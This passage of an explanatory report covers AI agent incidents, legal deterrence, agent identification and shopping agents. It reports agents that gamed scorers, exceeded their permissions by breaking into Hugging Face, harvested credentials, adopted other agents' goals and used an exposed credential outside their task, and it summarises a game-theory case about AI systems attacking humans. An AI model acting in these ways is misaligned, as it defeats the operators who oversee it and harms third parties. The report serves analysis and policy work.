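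Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier, a program that monitors for agents trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed other recent tests and found several more faults in how it had set up its isolated environments. Models had used these faults but had not compromised anything outside the environments.

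### Did the agents go rogue?

Security practitioners have good grounds for objecting to the word "rogue". They see the incidents as lapses in basic security, and argue that talk of rogue AI distracts from the people who should have prevented them. OpenAI's staff saw a warning and let the run continue. People had left working Hugging Face credentials where anyone could find them. Anthropic's test environment was online by mistake and AISI's deliberately. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all told their agents to hack something.

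Some descriptions of the incidents fit this view. Willison calls the Hugging Face intrusion an accidental attack. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, uses "rogue" in his title but prefers "genie behavior", which brings to mind the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. By contrast, Platformer's column *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to face what the attack implied. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

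In a post-mortem that hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed, the Cloud Security Alliance argues that basic security alone cannot stop such agents. It recommends treating every agent as an insider with privileged access and placing strict limits on it. The usual precautions may fall short partly because, according to Hugging Face's engineers, agents can test many more routes into a system than earlier attackers could and replace the failed ones faster. So 700 agents sharing their findings are more likely than a human attacker to find a single weakness among a company's hundreds of precautions.

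A security lapse let the agents reach Hugging Face, but it doesn't explain why they tried. OpenAI calls their behaviour misaligned and identifies four causes: cheating to earn a reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals. It found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during one of the main model's training runs, and that training had rewarded them.

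The transcripts published in August contradict Forlini's claim in July that the AI didn't know it was hacking. In their written reasoning, agents described the attack as unauthorised, and a few refused to take part because it was "clearly unethical". One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers, then went ahead when another agent posted the word "GO". Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. The agents still seem to have been careful, because a Hugging Face engineer cited by Forlini, Adrien Carreira, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

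The agents were pursuing a goal their operator had given them, but by means it had forbidden, like the bakery agent that ignored its owner's limit on deposits. The attack counts as a control incident under the US agencies' definition because no person had ordered it, whether or not anyone calls it rogue. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. That is closer to pursuing a goal of their own, although the group's purpose was still to pass the test.

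### Would it happen outside a test?

These were all hacking tests with some safeguards missing, so they are a poor guide to how an agent would behave in an ordinary office. OpenAI later measured how often its models attack infrastructure they should not touch during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. It also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both are OpenAI's estimates about its own products, and it made the second in hindsight. Anthropic likewise considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack.

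An episode from May makes this less reassuring. During a training run at OpenAI, an agent couldn't find a protein database file it needed, so it used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for it. The agent had permission to use the internet, and its task had nothing to do with hacking. This was minor compared with what happened in July, but agents in ordinary jobs will also come across missing files.

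No one knows how often they would react this way. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 came from particular hacking challenges, and one model accounted for most of the unsanctioned actions. At OpenAI, the 1,200 agents on the message board were a small share of the tens of thousands launched. OpenAI had a security team and detailed logs, yet it took 11 days to notice what the agents had been doing since 8 July. A business with one bookkeeping agent and no security staff might never notice.

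## Can an AI agent be deterred, or only blocked?

A shop can deter thieves through punishment, by prosecuting them, or through denial, by locking its jewellery in a cabinet. Prosecution discourages only thieves who care about punishment, but the locked cabinet also stops those who don't.

### When a threat works

The standard economic model of punishment goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment*. A would-be offender compares the gain from a crime, G, with the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment, p, multiplied by its size, S. They refrain when p × S is greater than G.

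Suppose a criminal could steal £9,000 from the bakery, and the police catch one such thief in ten. If the penalty is as bad for him as losing £100,000, it costs him £10,000 on average, so he doesn't steal. If the police caught only one thief in twenty, the same penalty would cost him £5,000 on average, and he would steal.

To apply the model to an AI agent, we can add a weight, w, for how much the sanction counts in the agent's choices. The threat then works only if w × p × S is greater than G. If the gain (G) is £9,000 and the chance of punishment (p) is one in ten, w × S must be greater than £90,000.

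| Weight on the sanction | What a £100,000 penalty counts for | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10,000 | Just over £90,000 |
| 0.5 | £5,000 | Just over £180,000 |
| 0.01 | £100 | Just over £9 million |
| 0 | Nothing | No penalty is enough |

At weight zero, even certain punishment fails, because any penalty multiplied by zero is still zero.

Lemieux and Abouzeid's review of 18 incidents found no sign of AI systems anticipating sanctions, which suggests that they give sanctions a weight near zero. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did respond to the threat of being failed on their test if they cheated. They tried to fool the scorer, which in the model is an attempt to lower p. An agent may therefore ignore a fine but give a lot of weight to anything that would stop it completing its task, though such a threat may also teach it to hide what it does.

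Threats can also fail against an AI system that does care what happens to it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a system with goals its owner dislikes already expects the owner to shut it down or retrain it. If it expects the same treatment whether or not it breaks the law, breaking the law adds no penalty. Economists likewise point out that someone who already faces execution has no further penalty to fear.

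### Punishing the principal

A fine can deter a bakery's owner even when it means nothing to the bakery's bookkeeping agent, and the owner can restrict the agent's permissions or buy a safer one. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, accept that making principals liable would give them some incentive to keep their agents within the law. A loyal agent would then also have a reason to avoid harming others, since the harm could cost its principal money. But that reason is weaker when harm is hard to detect or trace, so a loyal agent might still cause harm that nobody would notice.

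The threat also depends on the principal having enough money to lose. Suppose a one-person firm has £50,000 in assets and runs an agent with a 2% chance each year of causing £2 million of damage. A £3,000 safeguard would remove the risk. The expected damage is £40,000 a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a court can't collect more than the firm has, so the owner expects to lose only £1,000 (2% of £50,000) and saves money by going without the safeguard. Raising the damages to £20 million wouldn't change his expected loss. Lawyers call a defendant like this judgment-proof.

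A firm with £2 million in assets would expect to lose the full £40,000, so it would buy the safeguard. But if victims could identify the responsible firm only one time in twenty, its expected loss would fall to £2,000, and it would have no financial reason to buy the safeguard either.

Compulsory insurance is one answer to the shortage of money. An insurer covering the whole £2 million would charge at least £40,000 a year without the safeguard and much less with it, so the owner would save money by installing it. This works only if the insurer can check the safeguard and somebody stops uninsured firms from running agents. Lawmakers could also make the developer liable, since it usually has more money and controls how the model is trained, though it knows less about what each customer has asked the agent to do.

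Prison deters people who have no money to lose. But to convict someone of most serious crimes, prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind, which is hard when nobody told the agent to do what it did.

### Who intended the break-in?

The US law firm Alston & Bird (2026) wrote after the July incidents that a person who knowingly exploited a flaw to enter another organisation's systems would certainly be committing a crime, but that the question is harder for an autonomous agent. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and OpenAI's staff did not intend their agents to enter Hugging Face.

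At Hugging Face, the people involved had legal duties but apparently no intent. The agents' written reasoning contains something much closer to intent, but the law currently imposes duties on persons, not AI systems. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) explains that it is therefore unclear how an AI system could break the law.

According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a prosecutor could still build a case. Part of the Act covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. The paper suggests that it could be reckless to give a highly capable model the task of exploiting software, with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, so the prosecutor would still have to show that somebody intended the access.

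Cohen and colleagues also cite the case of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. The comparison is imperfect because Morris wrote his program to spread to other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay in an isolated environment. As of August 2026, no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

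In June, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the Act against people who use AI to break into computers. In the model, this raises the chance of punishment for criminals who direct their agents to attack. It doesn't settle what to do about operators whose agents attack without being told to.

British law may have a similar gap. The country's computer misuse law dates from 1990, and Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause real-world cyber harm should be an offence. Such an offence would better fit cases where nobody told the agent to break in, because a court could examine what precautions people took without having to find that anyone wanted the break-in.

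It would also encourage companies to keep records. Cohen and colleagues already advise them to write down the risks, the containment measures and who approved the decision before they reduce safeguards, because a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. Having to write the analysis may make staff think harder about the risks, but the document could also protect a company whose analysis was careful but wrong.

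### Training agents to obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer agents that obey the law even without the threat of punishment. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who obeys the law only when the penalty for breaking it would be too great. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent that takes this attitude on its principal's behalf an AI henchman. A henchman working for a thief would take the bakery's £9,000 if there were no chance of punishment. A law-following agent would refuse regardless of the size or likelihood of the penalty.

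Under their proposal, AI agents would have legal duties but no rights. They argue that if a knife could sense that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks to Spanish law for a precedent for giving duties to something that is not a legal person.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as an agent's intent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer it from the agent's instructions, the information it had and its written reasoning. Alternatively, a law for agents could forbid an act regardless of intent. If an agent makes false statements to take someone's property, the victim is harmed whether or not the agent had a guilty mind.

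The main objection is that nobody knows how to train an agent to follow the law reliably. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods often fail in the most advanced models and give no strong guarantee for more capable ones. The attack on Hugging Face also showed that an agent can recognise a rule without following it.

They reply that the state could require anyone who wants to deploy an agent in a high-stakes setting, above all in government, to demonstrate first that it follows the law. They also suggest technical measures to keep henchmen off large-scale computing infrastructure. The testing requirement would give a government department grounds to reject an agent, but passing the test would be weaker evidence than it seems, because models can increasingly tell tests from real use. A criminal running his own agent would not submit it for testing.

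Still, training for lawfulness avoids the drawback of training for obedience alone, which also makes an agent more useful to a thief.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein want to restore deterrence by giving AI systems legal rights. They consider future systems that are at least as capable as people and have goals that partly conflict with ours. In their model, humans and an AI system can each attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by humans include shutting the AI system down or retraining it. Each side's payoff is a number, and higher is better for that side.

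| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for it in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if both had held back.

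The paper argues that a promise not to shut AI systems down would not solve this, because humans would lose by keeping the promise and the AI would expect them to break it. It proposes letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it liked. In the paper's model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking. Fines could also deter an AI system that owned property, and courts could match the fine to the offence.

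The arithmetic assumes that a distant trade is worth as much as the next one. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more trades were needed, but this is true only if the value of future trades declines very slowly. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance after each trade that the relationship ends, perhaps because the company replaces the model. The expected total is then 3,000, and it never reaches 5,000 however long the two sides plan to trade. Larger trades could fix this, and they stress that their numbers are only illustrative. But AI companies replace models often, so a system might have good reason to doubt that it would still be running when the later trades took place.

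Even with trade, mutual attack remains a stable outcome in the model, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting AIs rights early, to signal that humans intend to cooperate.

Critics can object that rights would make a dangerous AI system more dangerous, because it could save its earnings and spend them on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on duties, such as not investing in weapons or political influence and not increasing its own capabilities without human oversight. They also argue that a system able to threaten humanity would attack if it had no rights, so granting them would at worst delay the conflict. This argument holds only if conflict is otherwise nearly certain. If people could control such a system by other means, giving it property would add a risk. Salib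 and Goldstein also concede that a sufficiently powerful AI would have no reason to trade with humans.

The proposal would not help the bakery much today. The threat of losing property can deter an AI system only if the system has goals that last beyond its current task, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly trying to pass a test. There were also hundreds of them, and it is unclear which of them would own the money or pay the fine. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems.

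### Withholding what the act requires

Denial works whatever the agent's motive. Bernardi and colleagues describe it as limiting access to the resources a harmful act requires, or to actuators, the controls through which a system acts on the world. In the model, denial reduces the chance that the act succeeds but doesn't change how much weight the agent gives to punishment. If that chance is zero, the expected gain is zero, even for an agent that ignores every penalty. An agent that doesn't weigh costs and gains may try anyway, but it will then fail because it has been blocked, not deterred.

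The bakery's owner could withhold several things from her bookkeeping agent:

- **Accounts:** a cloud company could require a verified person to open an account, so that the agent can't rent computers by itself.
- **Credentials:** the agent could have a bank login that shows statements but can't make payments.
- **Funds:** if it must buy things, it could use a prepaid card with £500 on it.
- **Physical controls:** if it also schedules the ovens, only someone standing at the panel should be able to raise the maximum temperature.

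All of this has to be in place before the agent acts; cutting off an agent that already has access is containment. It also has to hold everywhere the agent can reach. OpenAI had closed off its test environment except for one link to the outside, but it did not control the Hugging Face credentials that its agents found on the internet. Salib and Goldstein warn that a capable agent might also persuade a person to supply what it lacks.

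Denial burdens people who mean no harm. If the bakery makes 200 payments a month and the owner spends three minutes approving each, approvals take ten hours of her time, possibly more than the agent saves her, and by the hundredth payment she may be approving them without reading. Approving only payments to new recipients, say five a month, would take her 15 minutes, but an overpayment to an existing supplier would go through. The card's £500 limit would have stopped the £9,000 flour deposit, but it would also stop her agent from securing a genuine discount that required a deposit above £500. Identity checks at the cloud company would inconvenience every honest customer and might exclude some who lack the right documents.

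These precautions take the owner's time and make the agent less convenient to use, while much of the benefit goes to third parties the agent might otherwise harm. Without outside pressure, she will probably give the agent more access than is good for everyone else. Liability can correct this if she has enough to lose, because the threat gives her a reason to restrict what the agent can do even though it doesn't deter the agent itself.

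## How can an agent and whoever answers for it be identified?

Even a firm that can afford to pay damages has little financial reason to buy safeguards if victims can rarely trace a harm back to it. Better tracing would give it more reason to, and would also help people who can't wait for a court, such as website staff who need to know which visitor to block and whom to phone.

Suppose a visitor to a flour mill's website orders 40 sacks. The mill's staff might ask whether the visitor is an AI or a person, which agent it is, and who is responsible for it. Answering one doesn't settle the others. The way the visitor types may show that it is an AI, but not whose it is. A digital signature may show that the order came through Meta's shopping agent, but not which of Meta's customers sent it. And the mill may recognise a bakery's account without knowing whether the owner or her agent is logged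 in.

### What an agent identifier contains

An agent identifier is a checkable label that ties an agent's actions to a particular system and a responsible party. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed one for each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one user's continuing session with it. The model's name isn't enough, because thousands of businesses may run the same model with different instructions, and an attacker may have hijacked only one instance. The label combines a code for the system with a code for the instance. It also links to documentation, a record of past incidents, and the labels of any agents that the instance created or that created it.

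The last of these helps when agents delegate. In one of the paper's scenarios, a fraudster's agent creates several others, perhaps through different AI companies, that each make scam phone calls. The telephone company records a label with every call. When victims complain, the police can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The fraudster could avoid this by using an AI company that issues no labels, so the telephone company would have to refuse unlabelled agents.

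A label is useful only if others can check it. An attacker might alter a label in transit, forge one, or attach a genuine label to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures can guard against all three, but they can't show that the information was accurate when the label was made.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes identity binding and certification. Identity binding connects an agent to a person or company that the law can hold responsible. The paper compares it to a number plate, which connects a car to its driver through a registry. With certification, an auditor or someone else vouches for a fact about the agent, such as how much it may do unsupervised. Certificates have not always been reliable. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and the paper cites evidence that sites with its certificate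 were less trustworthy than sites without one.

### One signed order

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a website to check that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has allowed what it is trying to do. Suppose the bakery's owner wants her agent to buy flour from the mill. If the mill's website combined this design with the signatures that some agents already use, an order would go as follows.

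1. The owner logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for who she is, and registers her agent there.
2. She describes in plain English what the agent may do. Software turns this into precise rules, which she checks: the agent may order flour from this mill until 31 December, but it may not open a credit account. She then signs a delegation token, a digital document that contains the rules and refers to both her identity and the agent's.
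3. The agent places an order, attaches the token and signs the request with a private key, a secret number that a forger would not have.
4. The mill's website looks up the matching public key and uses it to check the signature.
5. It then checks that the token covers flour, that it hasn't expired and that the owner hasn't revoked it. If the agent had asked for a credit account, the website would refuse.
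6. The mill records the request, the token and its decision. It also sends the owner a receipt, as the digital consultant Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, recommends, so that she can challenge anything done in her name.

If the owner later complains that she needed only four sacks, the mill can use the record to prove that she let the agent order flour. They may still have to argue about whether 40 sacks was a reasonable order, but not about whose agent placed it.

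Steps 3 and 4 already work on parts of the web. Meunier and Major (2026) set out the method in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. According to the draft, a signature proves that someone holding a key published at a certain web address signed the message. It does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The signature also doesn't have to cover the contents of an order. Someone who intercepted a signed request could reuse the signature on the same site until it expired, and the draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. An agent can also sign the contents, and should do so if it buys things.

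The delegation steps are much less developed. OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app access to their calendar, for example, is built on the assumptions that a person is present to consent and that authority passes to a single app. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that agents break both assumptions. If a company uses OAuth unchanged, the agent either borrows its owner's login, so that websites can't tell the two apart, or holds a key that permits far too much. The paper found no widely deployed token that carries a verifiable chain of delegation. So if the bakery's agent asked a second agent to find the flour, the mill would have no standard way to trace the order back to the owner.

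### What is in use in 2026

The signing method is called Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, proposed it in May 2025, and an IETF working group adopted it in September 2026. Cloudflare checks signatures for the sites it serves, which made up 22.7% of all websites in May 2026. At most that share of sites benefits through Cloudflare, because each site's owner still has to decide what to do with the result.

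Not all agents that could sign their requests do so. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's service for running agents both sign their requests. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls the feature experimental and advises websites to keep relying mainly on network addresses. Meta's personal agent, Muse, started signing around 12 October without any announcement. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DataDome, a company that detects bots, noticed the change but still saw relatively few signed requests from Meta, though it gave no percentage.

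Even a signed request usually identifies the company that runs the agent, not the customer using it. If one user of the Muse agent places fraudulent orders, a shop that blocks Muse also loses every other Muse user. Cloudflare's answer is a Hashed User ID, a scrambled code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare also announced a coalition in November to take delegation to standards bodies, though it didn't name the members.

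Card networks have a stronger reason to identify who is responsible, because they have to resolve disputed payments. Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops tell genuine shopping agents from malicious bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers and authenticates agents before any transaction, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Both use Web Bot Auth, and Digital Transactions, a payments publication, reports that American Express plans to use it too. The networks have announced milestones more readily than transaction volumes. Westpac NZ (2026), for example, announced in February New Zealand's first fully authenticated agent payments on Mastercard's network.

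The US standards agency NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative the same month. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes a request for information on agent security, due in March, and a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, open for comment until 2 April. The law firm Pillsbury says the identity project may lead to a demonstration of how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. Nothing NIST produces through the initiative is binding, but its frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what large customers demand from suppliers.

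### Agents that carry no label

A thief has no reason to sign his agent's requests. Meunier and Major accept this, and say that their protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. An agent can also drop one web address and set up another. Websites therefore need some way to recognise agents that don't identify themselves.

An agent's behaviour on a website can help identify it. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where seven browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. The agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse differently from the students and from one another. A program trained on these differences detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one.

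Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, identified agents without watching their behaviour. They sent six agents to test sites protected by common anti-bot tools, and some of the agents got past every tool. The researchers could still tell all six from humans, and from each other, by combining details of the network connection, the request and the browser. Attempts at disguise often made an agent easier to spot. Wang and colleagues had found browser details less useful on their own, because several agents share the same browser, so combining several kinds of evidence probably helps. Both studies tested a handful of agents on artificial sites, and developers could make future agents behave more like people.

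These methods show that a visitor is an AI, but not that it means harm. A honeypot is a decoy computer with no legitimate visitors, so anyone who tries to break into it is an attacker. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a project of the research group Palisade, Reworr and Volkov (2024) gave their decoys written instructions for any AI reading them to do something unusual. Ordinary attack software ignores such text. A person might follow it, but would need several seconds to read it and respond, whereas the researchers' own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds.

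In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks, of which eight may have come from AI agents. That count may be too high, because at least one of the eight responded so slowly that the researchers suspected a human, but it would also have missed any agent that ignored the text. The trial took place before the current generation of agents, so it is weak evidence of how common such attacks are now.

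Newer agents are better at rejecting planted instructions, so *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies agents from what they write. Its decoys offer something an attacker wants, such as passwords, but first require the visitor to write a short text, such as a record explaining a system change. Models differ in their wording and in the details they include. The researchers used these texts, along with any model name the agent gave, to identify the right model among 15 candidates about 90% of the time. In a separate experiment with four candidates, they identified the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands, 92% of the time. When they told agents to give a false name, the names became useless but the writing still helped.

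Investigators can't identify who sent an agent from its model alone, but they may learn which company to ask. Chocron and colleagues propose that an investigator place a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it, and that the company then search its records for the session in which the text appeared. In their tests, simple markers worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to hide. For people who are trying to hide, they designed markers based on meaning, which survive rewording and are hard to filter out without making the agent worse at its task. Agents don't have to be registered in advance, but the method needs a company with records to search, so it couldn't trace a criminal who runs an open model on his own computer.

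### Agents with somebody else's label

Stolen credentials are harder to deal with than missing ones, because they pass every check. If a thief copied the private key of the bakery's agent, the mill would see a valid signature and a valid token. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The operator can only remove the key from its published list, and each website stops accepting the key when it next refreshes its copy of the list.

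The label would also point to the wrong person. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that relying heavily on labels could lead to false accusations against people who lack the expertise to show that the system failed. They recommend that investigators never treat a label as conclusive. A record of the stolen credentials used at Hugging Face, for instance, would have pointed to the credentials' owners.

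A hijacked agent presents the same difficulty without any theft. If hidden text causes the bakery's agent to order flour for a stranger, the agent signs the order with its own key. Mastercard acknowledges that a request can carry valid credentials and still not match what the customer intended. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes the more general point that an identity system shows who is making a request but not whether to grant it.

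The limits in the delegation token still help here, because the website applies them no matter who is giving the agent orders. The hijacked agent can buy flour from the mill but can't open a credit account. Loosemore would also put limits on important actions themselves, such as asking the customer to confirm an unusual order, because some agents will use an ordinary browser and look just like the customer.

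### Why most alarms would be false

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 99% of harmful sessions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million sessions, it would flag 99 harmful sessions and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be false.

| | Sessions | Flagged |
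|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are correct, or about 1%. If staff spent three minutes on each alarm, checking them all would take about 505 hours.

The general formula, with b for the share of sessions that are harmful, d for the share of harmful sessions the detector catches and f for the share of harmless ones it flags, is:

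share of alarms that are right = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Raising d to 100% would add only one correct alarm, so cutting false alarms matters far more. If the detector flagged only one harmless session in 10,000, about half its alarms would be right. The problem gets worse when the target is rarer. Palisade's decoys found about one possible AI agent per million attacks, and at that rate the original detector would be right in about one alarm in 10,000. Decoys that require something only an AI is likely to do quickly produce very few false alarms, which is a good reason to use them.

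Labels on honest agents also make it easier to find the dishonest ones. Suppose 900,000 of the million sessions carry labels that the website has good reason to trust, and all 100 harmful sessions are among the rest. The detector then examines only 100,000 sessions. It still catches 99 harmful ones but flags only 999 harmless ones, so about 9% of the sessions it flags are harmful, about nine times the share without labels. However, it would miss any harmful session that used a stolen label to pass as trusted.

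A website's response to an alarm should depend on how often alarms are wrong. If 1% of alarms are wrong, closing accounts or calling the police would be unreasonable, but asking the visitor to confirm the order by phone would take an honest customer less than a minute.

### Privacy and exclusion

The main objection to labels is that they would make it easier to watch people. An agent that shops, books doctors' appointments and answers email for someone leaves a detailed record of that person's life. If every action carries the same label, websites can link their records. Chan and colleagues raised this in their 2024 paper, along with the danger that governments might force AI companies to reveal who is behind a label. Their 2025 paper adds that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and put people at risk of harassment.

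They reply that a label needn't show a name. A trusted intermediary could hold the person's identity and release it only when the law requires, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations. A label could also confirm that some real person is responsible for the agent without saying who. Cloudflare's scrambled code is based on similar reasoning, though it would protect privacy better if each website received a different code. These designs make casual tracking harder, but they don't protect anyone from a government that can force the intermediary to reveal identities, and a database of who owns which agent would attract thieves.

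Another objection is that labels could shut out small developers and people who run their own agents. Anyone can publish a key and sign requests, but a website also has to decide which signatures to trust, and many will leave that decision to Cloudflare. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* complains that Cloudflare's list of approved agents is centralised, and that an agent must generate enough traffic to get onto it. A hobbyist's agent might never generate enough traffic to qualify.

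Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automated service that issues labels to people who run their own agents, much as Let's Encrypt gives websites free security certificates. But if anyone can get a label in a minute, a banned operator can quickly get a new one. Making labels expensive or slow to get would keep out more abusers, but also more hobbyists. The best compromise is probably to require more from operators as the stakes rise. The 2024 paper recommends limited trials, mainly for large payments and for agents that contact people, and would still let unlabelled agents use services, perhaps at a slower rate. A reader's agent could then browse the mill's prices without a label but would need one to order 40 sacks on credit.

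### What identification can do about each kind of harm

Identification helps most with faulty delegation. Neither the gym whose agent harassed its members nor the marketing firm that ran the agent was hiding. If each message had carried a label, a member could have complained to the marketing firm, which could have switched the agent off, and a court could have established that the gym was the principal. A firm that expects claims against it may prefer to leave labels off, so the messaging service should require labels.

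Labels work against malicious use mainly by keeping unlabelled agents away from valuable services. The criminal who bought the bakery's banking password would still get in, because the bank would see the owner's login. If his agent revealed which model it used, investigators might find him through the AI company, but only if that company keeps records. In the hidden-text case, the label leads to the bakery, which is a victim. The agent's log of what it had read is more useful, because it may lead to whoever wrote the text.

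When an agent pursues goals it came up with itself, a label tells others whom to contact, as long as the agent keeps using channels that attach one. The agent shouldn't control whether the label is attached. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes an arrangement in which the platform hosting the agent signs its requests, so the agent can't omit the signature while it stays on that platform. If the agent escapes the platform, it can send unsigned requests, and investigators then have to rely on other traces, such as the cancelled credentials that linked OpenAI to the Hugging Face break-in.

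When a mistake passes between several firms' agents, as with the misread invoice that the bakery's agent paid, there may be nobody to blame. But signed records at each firm would show where the false debt first appeared, so the firms could correct it there before other agents paid it too.

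## What protects people who hand economic decisions to AI?

Suppose the bakery's owner asks her agent to buy a good second-hand dough mixer by Saturday. The purchase can go wrong even if nobody means any harm. She didn't mention that she makes 60 loaves at a time, so the agent may choose a well-reviewed kitchen mixer that is far too small. She set a maximum price for the mixer but not for extras, so the agent may add a £900 service contract. A keen seller may have exaggerated his mixer's condition. If the agent's developer rewarded it for finding discounts, it may choose a £2,000 mixer marked down from £4,000 over an equally good one that was always £1,500.

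With the discount, the agent does well by its developer's measure and badly by the owner's. AI models often game their measures in tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in a set of hacking exercises took shortcuts or broke explicit rules, and GPT-5.4 did so in about 14% of runs. Shopping agents may cheat less often, but their cheating would be harder to notice. Testers can look for broken rules, but the owner may never learn that the £1,500 mixer existed.

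Millions of people now delegate purchases like this one. Meta released its Muse agent on 8 September 2026, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up by 21 October. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. OpenAI's agents, Dots, can also buy things through accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, after previously requiring a $100 plan. People are using these agents despite their doubts. When Muse came out, most consumers said they didn't trust AI enough to let it spend their money, according to Sataua (2026), in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*.

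Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when its AI agent, Muse, helps them complete a sale. That gives Meta a reason to want Muse to buy something even when the customer would do better to wait. Nobody has shown that this affects what Muse recommends, but customers would find it hard to tell if it did.

### How well do agents shop?

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents did all the buying and selling. In the larger version, 100 agents each shopped for a customer and 300 each represented a business. To find, say, a restaurant that served certain dishes and had outdoor seating, a customer's agent searched a directory, wrote to businesses, received offers and paid for one without asking anyone.

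The researchers scored each purchase by how much better off it left the customer:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. If the dishes usually cost $20, getting the right meal is worth $40, so an agent that finds it for $18 leaves its customer $22 better off. If the customer required outdoor seating and the restaurant turns out to have none, the customer is $18 worse off.

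When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, though the leading commercial models still beat a simple rule of buying the cheapest meal without checking the seating.

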